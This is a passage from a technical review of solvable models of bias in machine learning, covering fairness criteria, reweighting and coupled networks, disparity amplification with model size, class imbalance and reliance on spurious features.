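Label thresholds can produce a similar effect. When nearly everyone in a group has the same label, a student can reach high accuracy on that group by always predicting that label, without learning anything about the group's members. The group then looks well served when accuracies are compared. The effect is strongest if the other group is small and has a different label balance, since the student predicts the larger group's most common label for both groups.

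### Joint and separate training

One possible response is to split the data and train a separate classifier for each group, so that each student has to learn only one rule. But the minority's student then has very little data. If a student trained on both groups has two examples per dimension and the minority is 10% of the data, the minority's student has 0.2 examples per dimension.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared the two approaches for a 10% minority at several levels of rule similarity. When the rules were similar enough, the joint student was more accurate on the minority than a student trained on the minority alone, an effect they call positive transfer. At intermediate sample sizes, joint training also improved accuracy on the majority, even though the added minority examples followed a slightly different rule.

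Whether to train one student jointly or split the dataset depends on the amount of data as much as on how different the groups are. With very few examples, the joint student overfits, and the minority loses more accuracy than the majority does. With very many, the majority has enough examples of its own and the minority's interfere, so the majority no longer gains from joint training. If the rules differ, joint training must eventually become worse for the minority too. In the worked case with unlimited data, the joint student has an error of 18.5% on the minority, whereas a separate student would learn the minority's teacher perfectly.

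### Comparison with photographs and medical surveys

To test whether real data behave like this, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They took 20,000 photographs, converted them into numerical features with an image network trained on other pictures, and grouped them by whether the person wore lipstick. They then trained logistic regression to predict whether the person had wavy hair. The two groups' features formed overlapping clusters, as in the model. They also removed examples until both groups had the same share of positive labels, so that differences in label balance could not explain the result.

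With the training set's size fixed, the error was lower on whichever group was well represented, and the two error curves crossed as the groups' shares varied. The teacher-mixture model and a second dataset show the same pattern. The second dataset is a US survey of medical spending with about 150 features. Its groups were older and younger people, and the student had to predict whether a person's expenses exceeded a threshold.

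Comparing the shapes of the curves is not a very demanding test. The researchers chose wavy hair because its two curves were conveniently symmetric. With other attributes the crossing point moved or disappeared, and they report that the model can also reproduce those patterns with suitable parameters. But the model has nine adjustable parameters, so it can produce many different curves. Estimating them from the features and labels first, and then predicting the errors, would provide stronger evidence. The experiments do show that groups of photographs and survey respondents can differ in the ways the model describes, and that a simple classifier trained on them favours the larger group.

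### Reweighting the loss, and conflicts between fairness measures

If the group of each training example is available, one can try to correct the bias during training. Whether the correction works depends on what should be equal. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues considered five criteria:

| Criterion | What must be equal in both groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people who receive a positive prediction |
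| Equal opportunity | The share of people with a positive label who receive a positive prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The share of correct predictions |
| Equal odds | The rates of positive predictions among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels |
| Predicted parity | The share of people with a given prediction who have a given true label |

They split predicted parity into one version for positive labels only and one for both labels, which gives six measures.

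Impossibility theorems show that statistical parity, equal odds and predicted parity cannot all hold exactly when the groups have different shares of positive labels, apart from trivial cases. Suppose 61% of the first group and 39% of the second have positive labels. A perfect classifier satisfies equal odds and predicted parity but violates statistical parity, because it selects 61% of the first group and 39% of the second. An imperfect classifier that gives a positive prediction to 80% of people with positive labels and 20% of people with negative labels in both groups satisfies equal odds but violates predicted parity, because its positive predictions are correct 86% of the time in the first group and only 72% of the time in the second.

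Since exact fairness is often out of reach, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measured how far each student was from it. For each criterion, they computed the mutual information between group membership and the relevant outcome, such as a correct prediction. It is zero if the outcome is independent of the group and grows with the dependence. A drawback is that it also depends on group size. In the worked case, with accuracies of 79.5% and 100%, the mutual information is about 0.049 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the minority makes up 10% of the population but only 0.010 if it makes up 1%, even though the minority's accuracy is the same in both cases.

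The first remedy multiplies the loss on each example by a weight. The weight depends on two numbers between 0 and 1, w₊ for group + and w₁ for positive labels. An example from group + with a positive label has the weight w₊ × w₁. For group −, w₊ is replaced by 1 − w₊, and for a negative label, w₁ is replaced by 1 − w₁. If both numbers are 0.5, all examples count equally. If w₊ is 0.9, each example from group + counts nine times as much as one from group −, so a group + that makes up 10% of the data has the same total weight as group −.

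The replica equations give the accuracies and all the fairness measures for any choice of weights. In the published example, with a minority of 10% and q_T = 0.8, the measures reached their optima at different values of w₊. Tuning the weights for equal opportunity would therefore miss the best setting for equal accuracy. Several optima were close together only for w₁ = 0.1, where the accuracy on both groups dropped sharply. Experiments with the CelebA photographs gave similar results.

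The parameters suggest that these conflicts arise because a single linear student cannot follow two teachers. Changing the weights only moves the student's one boundary to a different compromise. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues instead see the conflicts as agreeing with the impossibility theorems and extending them to approximate fairness. In this example, Δ₊ = 2, Δ₋ = 0.5, m₊ = 0.3, m₋ = 0.1 and both label thresholds are 0.5. The share of positive labels is then Φ(0.8/√2) in the minority and Φ(0.4/√0.5) in the majority, both equal to 71%. A perfect classifier would therefore satisfy every criterion, so the theorems do not force any conflict.

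### Coupled networks

The second remedy gives each group its own student and lets the two students share what they learn. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this method coupled neural networks, although each network in the solvable version is again a linear classifier. Training minimizes

L = loss of w₊ on group + + loss of w₋ on group − + λ/2 × (|w₊|² + |w₋|²) + γ/2 × |w₊ − w₋|².

The last term is an elastic penalty of strength γ that pulls the two weight vectors together. If a is the average of the two vectors and D is their difference, the penalties add up to λ|a|² + (λ/4 + γ/2)|D|², so a larger γ discourages differences between the students without penalizing their average more. At γ = 0, the students train separately. As γ grows without limit, their weights become identical, though each keeps its own threshold.

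The best γ is zero for unrelated teachers, because neither group's data help with the other. It tends to infinity for identical teachers, because the students should then pool all their data. If the teachers' rules are similar but not the same, the best value lies between these extremes. In practice, one chooses γ by testing several values on held-out data. The method keeps the benefit of positive transfer without fitting one rule to both groups.

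In the example where reweighting worked poorly, all the fairness measures were optimal at similar values of γ. The gap between the two groups' accuracies was also smallest in that range, and accuracy on the majority did not fall. Preliminary results on the CelebA photographs showed the same advantage over reweighting.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the theorems rule out satisfying the criteria exactly and the coupled students satisfy them only approximately. The example is also easy because both groups had the same share of positive labels, as did the groups in the photographs after the researchers balanced them. If the shares differ, better learning eventually makes the conflict worse. With enough data, each student approaches its own teacher, and with label shares of 61% and 39% the pair would then violate statistical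 parity by the full difference. Coupled networks can remove conflicts caused by fitting two rules with one boundary, but not those caused by different label shares.

The method works well in the teacher-mixture model partly because both use one linear rule for each group. Real groups may differ in more complicated ways, and the researchers warn that correlations in real data could make the method less effective. They call for tests with deep networks and more complex datasets.

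Coupled networks also require the group membership of every new input, to determine which student makes the prediction, whereas reweighting uses it only during training and then applies the same classifier to everyone. This requirement is often not a problem when prescribing a drug, since a doctor usually knows the patient's sex. In hiring or lending, the information may be missing, and many people would object to a different rule for each group even if it made the decisions more accurate.

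Where group membership is unknown, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest assigning the groups by standard clustering. Their equations also cover students trained on partly wrong groups. The coupled students tolerated such errors better than reweighting, which brought the two accuracies close together only at extreme weights that badly reduced accuracy on the majority. But once about 25% of the examples were in the wrong group, the optima of the fairness measures moved apart again. Clustering could easily make that many errors. For groups of equal size and variance, even an observer who knows the shift vector assigns 8% of inputs wrongly at a variance of 0.5 and 24% at a variance of 2, and a clustering algorithm must first estimate that vector from the data.

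## Class imbalance, model size and the amplification of group differences

The student in the teacher-mixture model has one weight per input dimension, so the model cannot show how the gap between groups depends on network size. Subramonian and colleagues made the student's size adjustable. They compared one student trained on both groups with a separate student for each group, and calculated when sharing a student widens the gap. Other solvable models deal with class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than the other, as in fraud detection.

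### Three measures of disparity

In the model of Subramonian and colleagues, the inputs of both groups have mean zero but different covariance matrices. Each group has its own linear teacher and its own level of label noise. The student is a random-feature network like that of Tripuraneni and colleagues, but without the nonlinear activation: ridge regression on m random projections of the d input features. The error R on a group is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the noise-free values. Three measures compare the groups:

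- The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap when each group has its own student, |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|.
- The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap when one student f learns from all the data, |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|.
- The amplification of difficulty disparity (ADD) is ODD/EDD.

The errors are averages over random training sets. Bias amplification means an ADD above 1. If separate students have errors of 0.10 and 0.15 on the two groups and the shared student has errors of 0.08 and 0.20, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.12, so the ADD is 0.12/0.05 = 2.4.

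### Why amplification occurs with equal groups

A case with unlimited data shows the simplest cause. Suppose the groups are the same size, their inputs have variances of 2 and 1 in every direction, and their teachers differ by a vector of length 1. If the students have at least as many parameters as features, each separate student recovers its own teacher, so the EDD is zero. The shared student minimizes the total squared error. The same mistake in its weights adds twice as much error in the first group, so its weights are (2T₁ + T₂)/3, which is closer to the first teacher even though the groups have equal numbers of examples. Its errors are 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 on the first group and 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44 on the second.

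A larger gap does not always mean that a group is worse off. Subramonian and colleagues derived a simple formula for equally sized groups whose feature variances decay as power laws, faster in group 1 than in group 2. Without a penalty, with at least as many parameters as features and with enough examples, the formula for a large number of features is

ADD = c/|c − 1|,

where c is the label-noise variance of group 2 divided by that of group 1. The ADD is 1.25 for c = 5, 2 for c = 2, and infinite for c = 1. In the derivation, the shared student has the same error on group 2 as a separate student would, and no error on group 1. The inputs of group 2 vary so much more in nearly every direction that they determine the weights far more precisely than group 1 needs. The gap grows only because sharing helps group 1. Someone who chose between designs by the ADD alone could reject a change that helps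 one group and harms neither, so it is better to look at the four errors as well.

### Features and parameters per sample

The axes of Subramonian and colleagues' phase diagram are the number of features per sample, φ = d/n, and the number of parameters per sample, ψ = m/n. They calculated it for two groups of equal size with input variances of 2 and 1, different teachers, equal label noise and almost no penalty.

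Much of the diagram can be explained by comparing the number of independent directions a student can adjust with the number of examples it trains on. A student can adjust only as many directions as the smaller of m and d. Without a penalty, its error has a double-descent peak where this number equals its number of training examples. The shared student trains on all n examples and each separate student on n/2, so with n = 400 the shared student's error peaks at 400 adjustable directions and the separate students' errors peak at 200. Noise in the shared student's weights adds more error in the group with the larger input variance, so the gap between the groups peaks where the shared student's error does.

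| Parameters per sample (ψ) | Features per sample (φ) | ADD |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Any | About 1 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Below 1, since the separate students are at their peak |
| Above 0.5 | 0.5 | Below 1, for the same reason |
| 1 | Above 1 | At its highest, since the shared student is at its peak |
| Well above 1 | About 1 | Far above 1 |
| Well above 1 | Above 1 | Levels off above 1 |

Subramonian and colleagues argue that these peaks are only part of the explanation, because the value the ADD settles at in very large models also depends on φ. With more features than samples, the shared student's gap shrinks as the model grows beyond ψ = 1, which fits the finding of Tripuraneni and colleagues that larger models lose less accuracy under covariate shift, but the ADD stays above 1. With about as many features as samples, the gap widens with model size before levelling off. Making a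 model larger therefore does not reliably reduce disparities.

The ADD also depends on the penalty. At φ = 0.75, a strong penalty keeps the ADD close to 1 for models of any size. As the penalty weakens, the ADD rises above 1 in over-parameterized models and falls below 1 in smaller ones. Near ψ = 1 it first falls and then rises, so an intermediate penalty is best. Stopping training early has roughly the same effect as a stronger penalty. A practitioner could therefore choose the penalty or the stopping time by measuring the overall error and the ADD on held-out data, although measuring the ADD also requires training separate models.

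In a variant with a 90% majority and one teacher for both groups, some features varied only in the minority. These features help determine the minority's labels, so they are not spurious, but the shared student learned little about them. In some settings, its error stayed higher on the minority than on the majority however large the model was.

### Tests on synthetic data and coloured digits

With 400 synthetic training examples, the measured disparities closely followed the theory, although the largest ones varied considerably between runs. This confirms that the formulas are useful well before the proportional limit, but the data came from the distribution the theory assumes.

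Colored MNIST, a harder test, consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Subramonian and colleagues chose each colour at random, treated the colours as groups, and flipped 5% of the training labels of red digits and 25% of those of green digits. They then trained convolutional networks, either one shared by both groups or a separate one for each. As training went on, the gap between the groups became much larger with separate networks than with a shared one. According to the theory, noise in a shared network's weights harms both groups about equally because red and green digits follow the same rule and have nearly the same covariance, whereas a separate network for green digits learns only from the noisier labels.

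The noise ratio in this experiment is 5, for which the power-law formula predicts amplification if group 2 is the noisier one. The experiment showed the opposite because the formula assumes very different covariances, so noise levels alone do not determine whether a shared model amplifies bias. When the networks' last hidden layer was widened and both colours had 5% noise, the shared network's gap shrank and levelled off, as predicted, but the gap between separate networks did not shrink as the simplest version of the argument implies it should. The experiment with unequal noise supports the theory's account of reduced disparities. Evidence that real networks amplify disparities comes from earlier work by Bell and Sagun, who observed amplification with balanced groups.

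### Rare labels and the choice of measure

Class imbalance means that one label is rare. It differs from group imbalance because a small group can still have as many positive as negative labels. In *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of class imbalance. In the first, each class has its own input distribution, as when one species is rarer than another in an ecosystem. In the second, all inputs come from one distribution and an unknown rule makes a few of them anomalies, such as the power grid components that will cause a failure.

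In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) solved a model of the first form. Their inputs are lists of L symbols, such as pixel colours or amino acids. The two classes have slightly different means but the same covariance, and the label is the class an input came from. The student is a linear support vector machine with a threshold b. Its loss on an example is zero only if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least a margin κ. The replica method gives the student's performance when L and the number of examples in each class grow in proportion.

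On new inputs, the student's output is Gaussian with variance q and mean r/2 − b for positive examples and −r/2 − b for negative ones. The student therefore correctly classifies a fraction Φ((r/2 − b)/√q) of the positives and Φ((r/2 + b)/√q) of the negatives. Imbalance in the training data mainly affects b, for the same reason as in the teacher-mixture model. The table compares two thresholds for r = 2√q and a test set with 10% positives.

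| Measure | b = 0 | b = 1.5√q |
|---|---|---|
| Positives classified correctly | 84% | 31% |
| Negatives classified correctly | 84% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the first two rows | 84% | 65% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 92% | 92% |

The last measure is the probability that a random positive example has a higher output than a random negative one. Since the threshold shifts both outputs equally, this measure does not reflect whether the student misses most of the rare class. Accuracy even improves when the student does so. Loffredo and colleagues therefore rely mostly on balanced accuracy, which was highest near equal class sizes in their calculations.

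A larger margin κ raises the best balanced accuracy but makes the student more sensitive to the relative sizes of the classes. With a very large margin, the student performs no better than chance unless the classes are almost equal in size.

### Undersampling, oversampling and mixtures

Two simple ways to equalize the classes are undersampling, which discards examples of the common class, and oversampling, which repeats examples of the rare one. In this theory, oversampling is the same as giving the rare class a larger weight in the loss. With 100 positive and 900 negative examples, full undersampling leaves 100 of each, while full oversampling counts every positive nine times, for 900 of each. A mixture halfway between them counts every positive five times and keeps 500 negatives.

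Loffredo and colleagues compared these options by balanced accuracy. Full undersampling was never the best in the cases they calculated. A mixture did best under severe imbalance, and full oversampling did best under milder imbalance. Discarding negatives wastes information, but repeating a few positives many times makes the student depend heavily on chance details of a small sample. They expect the best mixture to vary with the size of the dataset, the similarity of the classes and the margin. They studied only mixtures that end with equal classes, so their result shows how to balance a dataset but not whether balance is the best target for every measure.

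The theory predicted the balanced accuracy of support vector machines that classified images of odd and even digits, pullovers and shirts, and straight and wavy hair. The agreement was only qualitative for zeros and ones, whose covariances differ more. In tests on digits, Loffredo and colleagues trained a generative model on the rare class and used it to create new positive examples and to select negatives. This gave better results than random resampling. The generated examples contain variation that copies of existing examples lack. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 images also did better with classes of equal size than with a ratio of one to ten, but this experiment did not compare mixtures.

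### The best training share for anomaly detection

The model of Pezzicoli and colleagues draws inputs from one Gaussian cloud and labels them with a teacher perceptron that has a threshold b₀. The natural share of anomalies is ρ₀ = Φ(b₀), or 27% for b₀ = −0.6 and 2.3% for b₀ = −2. The shares in the training set, ρ_train, and in the test set are separate quantities. The student learns its own weights and threshold by minimizing the number of training errors. A temperature sets the amount of noise in training and corresponds roughly to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The replica equations give the student's threshold and its overlap with the teacher.

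If 10% of the training set is anomalies, a student that labels everything normal is wrong on only 10% of the examples, whichever way its weights point. Many students share this error rate, so noisy training tends to end at one of them. Raising the share of anomalies increases their error. In the calculations, training at the natural share was never best for either the overlap or the threshold. Noise did little harm below a certain temperature, but performance dropped quickly above it.

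The best share of anomalies was usually not 50%. With 1.1 examples per dimension, balanced accuracy peaked with slightly more anomalies than normal examples. With eight examples per dimension, the overlap peaked at about 45% anomalies, while accuracy on a balanced test set peaked at about 55%. The best share does not consistently rise or fall as the amount of data or the rarity of anomalies changes.

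Pezzicoli and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. The first favours more anomalies. They lie close to the teacher's boundary, so each one gives more information about the boundary's position than a normal example does. For b₀ = −2, the average anomaly is 0.37 standard deviations beyond the boundary, while the average normal example is 2.06 standard deviations from it. If the threshold were given, a training set of only anomalies would be ideal. The second effect favours more normal examples. A student that must learn the threshold can place its boundary almost anywhere in the sparse region between the two classes, and more normal examples help to fill that region.

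Experiments with perceptrons, networks on CIFAR-10, and a small set of industrial images were consistent with these results. Balanced accuracy tracked the overlap best, though imperfectly, and precision (the share of predicted anomalies that are real) was the best guide to the threshold.

### When to equalize the data

Both theories of class imbalance imply that it is a mistake to train on heavily imbalanced data or to judge the result by accuracy on a test set with the same imbalance. The best share of positives in the training data differs between them because the classes have different shapes. In the model of Loffredo and colleagues, the classes have the same covariance, so exchanging them leaves the problem unchanged. For a fixed total number of examples, training with 30% positives must therefore give the same balanced accuracy as training with 70%, and if balanced accuracy has a single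 peak, it must be at 50%. Anomalies and normal examples lack this symmetry. Pezzicoli and colleagues expect the best share to move away from 50% for separate clouds too if one class is narrower than the other, much as group variance affects resampling in the teacher-mixture model. Equal shares are a sensible starting point, but nearby values are worth testing.

Pezzicoli and colleagues write that their results apply equally to resampling and reweighting. This is doubtful when data are limited, because every anomaly in their training set is an independent draw rather than a copy, and Loffredo and colleagues found that copying a few examples many times can be worse than a mixture. The best share of anomalies when collecting new data may therefore not be the best when repeating old data. Pezzicoli and colleagues also note, citing *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*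 (2022), that resampling and reweighting affect stochastic gradient descent differently. Subramonian and colleagues also found that equal group sizes do not ensure equal errors.

Some remedies for class imbalance change the loss rather than the data. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, derived a closed-form approximation for the test error of several such methods on high-dimensional Gaussian classes. These include logit adjustment, which shifts the outputs during training according to how common each class is, and class-dependent temperature, which rescales the outputs by class. The approximation makes it possible to tune and compare the methods analytically. Mor and Carmon also tested it on imbalanced versions of three image datasets.

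*A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) starts from the Bayes optimal classifier, which is built from the true class distributions and makes the fewest possible errors. Its error depends on the imbalance and on how well the classes are separated. For the classes in the table of measures above, with 10% positives, the most accurate threshold is b = 1.1√q. The classifier then correctly classifies 98% of the negatives but only 46% of the positives. More training data would not help the rare class here, because when every error counts the same, the best classifier misses many of its members.

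## How much weight a trained model puts on a spurious feature

When one label is rare, a student errs because it fits its threshold to the common class. A spurious feature causes a similar failure, in which the student learns a rule that suits most of its examples but is wrong on those that break the correlation. A model with two features is enough to show when this happens.

Suppose the label g equals a core feature x, and a spurious feature s has a correlation of 0.9 with x. Both features have mean zero and variance 1. A linear student predicts w_c × x + w_s × s. With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares gives w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The strong correlation does no harm, because any weight on s would add errors wherever s and x differ.

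Now add a ridge penalty of λ(w_c² + w_s²) to the mean squared error. The best weights solve

(1 + λ)w_c + 0.9w_s = 1,
0.9w_c + (1 + λ)w_s = 0.9.

For λ = 1, the solution is w_c = 0.373 and w_s = 0.282. When x rises by 1 in the training distribution, s rises by 0.9 on average, so the student's output rises by 0.373 + 0.9 × 0.282 = 0.627. If the correlation reverses, the output rises by only 0.373 − 0.9 × 0.282 = 0.119.

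The student splits the weight between x and s because this lowers the penalty and barely changes the outputs when the features are nearly equal. Two weights of 0.5 have a penalty of 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. The inputs have a variance of 1.9 in the direction where x and s move together and 0.1 in the direction where they move apart. Ridge regression keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the correct weight in a direction of variance v. This is 66% in the first direction but only 9% in the second, which is the only one that distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one.

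The spurious weight is 0.9λ/((1 + λ)² − 0.81). It rises with the penalty λ to a peak of 0.313 at λ = 0.44, then falls towards zero as the penalty shrinks all the weights.

The spurious feature s helps a penalized student on the training distribution. At λ = 1, the student's mean squared error is 0.154, while a student with the same penalty but no access to s has an error of 0.25. After the reversal, the error of the student with s rises to 0.791, and the error of the student without it stays at 0.25.

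### The general theory for regression

Bombari and Mondelli extended this calculation to high-dimensional features and limited data. The core and spurious blocks of their input have d coordinates each, and the linear teacher θ puts zero weight on the spurious ones. To measure how much the student relies on the spurious block, they pair that block with a new core block and compute the covariance C between the student's output and the original label. If the student still tends to answer "boat" when the truck is in front of blue water, only the background can be responsible. A student that ignores the background has C = 0. In the two-feature example, C is 0.282 × 0.9, or 0.254.

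They proved that for Gaussian inputs, with n and d growing in proportion, C approaches

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole input and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The expression (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ gives the ridge weights for unlimited data and a penalty of τ. The effective penalty τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ]/n.

The right-hand side is positive, so τ is larger than λ, and a shortage of data acts like a stronger penalty. If there are more examples than input coordinates, τ is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n). Without a penalty, the expected value of C over the label noise is zero, as in the two-feature example.

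Bombari and Mondelli derived three upper bounds on C from this formula. One is the strength of the covariance between the blocks, since a student cannot exploit a correlation that isn't there. Another falls as the penalty grows, because the output itself shrinks. The remaining bound is proportional to τ and depends on two properties of the spurious block:

- its largest variance in any direction, which raises the bound;
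- its smallest remaining variance in any direction once the core block is known, which lowers the bound. In the two-feature example this is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

These bounds describe the direction of each effect better than its size. For the two-feature example, the bounds are 0.9, 3.61 and 4.26, while the true value is 0.254.

### What makes a spurious feature easy

Researchers often attribute reliance on spurious features to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained models to rely on features that are easier to learn, but they disagree about what makes a feature easy. Bombari and Mondelli measure ease by the largest eigenvalue of the spurious block's covariance matrix. A blue background is easy in this sense because its pixels vary together, so a few directions contain most of its variance. Ridge regression shrinks the weights least in those directions.

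Their synthetic data make the effect easy to calculate. Each of 400 core coordinates has a partner among 400 spurious ones, and the label depends on a single core coordinate plus noise. If its partner has variance v, of which β remains once the core coordinate is known, the general formula reduces to

C = τ(v − β)/(β + τ(1 + v) + τ²).

With 2,000 examples, β = 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the effective penalty is about 1.19, and the formula gives C = 0.14 for v = 1, 0.33 for v = 2 and 0.53 for v = 4. The values measured in the experiments also rose with v and fell with β.

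Raising v at fixed β also raises the correlation between the partners, from 0.71 to 0.87 to 0.94, so this design does not isolate ease of learning. But the conclusion also holds when the correlation is fixed. If the spurious feature in the two-feature example doubles in size while its correlation stays at 0.9, C rises from 0.254 to 0.479. The student's response after a reversal is then −0.219, so its output falls when the core feature rises.

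Bombari and Mondelli ran a test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, treating the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the spurious one. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the border, which spreads its variance over more directions, and divided the largest eigenvalue by the total variance to remove the effect of the feature's size. Both linear and random-feature students relied less on the border as the noise increased. Boats and trucks can extend beyond the central square, so some of the reliance counted as spurious may be use of the object itself.

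### The trade-off with ordinary test error

In the photograph experiment, the students that relied more on the border also had lower test errors on ordinary pictures. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with noisy labels and enough data, a small penalty lowers the in-distribution test error, and C rises with the penalty at least until that error has passed its minimum. Their proof assumes that the core coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the training distribution therefore selects a student with a positive C, and a slightly smaller penalty would reduce its reliance on the spurious feature.

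The proof requires a lot of data when the correlation is strong. For many pairs of features like those in the two-feature example, it requires at least 40 examples per input coordinate, and more if the labels are noisy. By Bombari and Mondelli's figures, MNIST has about 30 examples per coordinate and CIFAR-10 about 17. However, they found the same pattern in simulations with 2.5 examples per coordinate, so the trade-off probably holds with much less data than the proof requires.

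A larger C also raises the minimum possible error once the correlation is broken. If the student's outputs and the true values both have mean zero and variance 1, the mean squared error on inputs with independent blocks is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.27.

### Over-parameterization as a hidden penalty

An unpenalized linear student does not rely systematically on the spurious block, but over-parameterized two-layer networks can, even with almost no penalty. When Bombari and Mondelli trained such networks on images of boats and trucks and on coloured digits, C stayed clearly above zero.

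They explained this with a random-feature student that has many more features p than examples. Its activation function can be split into a linear part with slope μ₁ and a nonlinear remainder with mean square μ̃². They proved that on a new input the student makes nearly the same prediction as a linear student with a ridge penalty of

λ̃ = (μ̃²/μ₁²) × 2d/n + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

The first term remains when λ is zero because the nonlinear remainders of two different inputs are almost uncorrelated. The remainders increase each training example's similarity to itself but barely change its similarity to the others, so the student can fit part of an example's label without changing its predictions on other inputs. This leaves less of the label for the linear part to fit, as a penalty would.

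The formula predicts that activations closer to linear should produce less spurious reliance. Bombari and Mondelli checked this with 2,000 synthetic examples and no explicit penalty. For the tanh activation, the hidden penalty is about 0.05, and C was clearly positive. For an activation with a much weaker nonlinear part, the hidden penalty is about 0.005, and C was close to zero.

Widening this kind of network slightly reduces its effective penalty, because the hidden term does not depend on p and the other term falls as p grows. Adding features therefore does not necessarily make the problem worse. The network's reliance on the spurious feature comes from a nonlinear activation combined with limited data.

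### Memorizing the exceptions

So far the student has seen the core feature exactly as the teacher uses it, but a photograph can be blurred or a measurement imprecise. Suppose the student in the two-feature example sees x with added noise of variance 1. Even with unlimited data and no penalty, the best weights are now 0.160 on the core feature and 0.756 on the spurious one. The spurious feature is now the better guide to the label, so a student that minimizes average error has to use it. The response to the true core value is 0.840 in training and −0.521 after a reversal.

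Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied classifiers with a noisy core feature. They divided the data into groups by label and spurious attribute, and recorded the worst-group error, the highest error on any group. One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs, where few blond people are men. The other used Waterbirds, an edited dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land.

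Ordinary training gave a poor worst-group error for models of every size. Reweighting the loss so that all groups count equally worked for small networks but not for large ones:

| Training on CelebA | Network | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All sizes | Above 50% |
| Reweighted | Smallest | 25.6% |
| Reweighted | Large, no training errors | Above 60% |
| Majority subsampled | Large | 15.1% |

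On Waterbirds, a reweighted student with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while students large enough to fit every training example had one of at least 42.4%. Even so, the students' average error fell as they got larger.

A large model can memorize an example by fitting accidental details that no other example shares. If 900 of 1,000 training examples follow the spurious correlation and 100 break it, a student that relies on a nearly noiseless spurious feature has to memorize the 100 exceptions. If the core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise of variance 1, a student that relies on it misclassifies about 16% of all examples and has to memorize at least 159. If training favours the solution with the least memorization, the student will use the spurious feature. It then makes no training errors but fails on new exceptions, whose accidental details it has not memorized.

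### The linear model and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues turned this account into a theorem about logistic regression. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The core feature has mean y (the label, +1 or −1) and variance σ_core². The spurious feature has mean a (the spurious attribute, also +1 or −1) and variance σ_spu². The noise features have total variance σ_noise². If N is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so the student can memorize an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which barely changes any other prediction.

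When a student can classify every training example correctly, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty ends, up to scale, at the solution of

minimize |w|² subject to y × (w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Memorizing an example increases |w|² by an amount proportional to 1/σ_noise². Sagawa and colleagues showed that a student can use the spurious number and not the core one with a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of exceptions. Every student that uses the core number and not the spurious one has a squared norm of at least a multiple of n/σ_noise², because the core number is noisy and the student must memorize a constant fraction of all n examples. If exceptions are rare enough, the student that uses the spurious number has the smaller norm.

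The full theorem covers students that mix both features. For N large enough, the worst-group error is at least 2/3, with high probability, if

- at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, and there are at least 100 exceptions;
- σ_core² is at least 1;
- σ_spu² is at most 1/(16 log(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ_noise² is at most n_maj/600².

With unlimited data and no noise features, a reweighted student with σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0 and the same share of exceptions has a worst-group error below 1/4.

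The conditions are extreme, requiring more than 200,000 examples and, at that size, a spurious variance of at most about 0.004. The evidence for more ordinary proportions comes from simulations. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them exceptions, reweighted random-feature models had a worst-group error of 28.5% at the best size, which was too small to fit all the data, and about 55% when they were very large. But larger models did better on the worst group when the two groups were equally large, when the spurious feature was sufficiently noisy, or when pure noise replaced the spurious features.

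### Why upweighting fails and subsampling helps

The group weights do not appear in the minimization above. They multiply the loss on each example, but a student that fits every example can bring that loss close to zero, and multiplying it by nine then leaves it close to zero. After long enough training, ordinary and reweighted logistic regression therefore reach the same classifier.

Subsampling, which is undersampling applied to groups, changes the constraints themselves. In the example with 1,000 inputs, it leaves 100 majority examples and 100 exceptions. A student that uses the spurious feature still has to memorize 100 examples, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorize only about 32, so the core feature has become the one that requires less memorization.

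Subsampling worked on CelebA although it kept only 3.4% of the training data. The large subsampled network had a much lower worst-group error than the smallest reweighted network and about the same average error (11.1% compared with 11.3%). On Waterbirds, where subsampling kept 4.6% of the data, larger models also had lower average and worst-group errors. But subsampling reduced average accuracy on CelebA, where large networks trained normally on all the data had an average error as low as 4.6%.

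A strong ridge penalty also helped large reweighted models, because it stopped them from fitting every example and so let the example weights affect the fitted model again. Without reweighting, a strong penalty did not improve the worst-group error in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Bombari and Mondelli's result that a penalty increases spurious reliance is compatible with this, because the unpenalized students differ. Theirs is linear and has already learned the exact core feature, so a penalty cannot improve it, whereas the student of Sagawa and colleagues has memorized its exceptions, which a penalty makes harder.

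### Later work on upweighting

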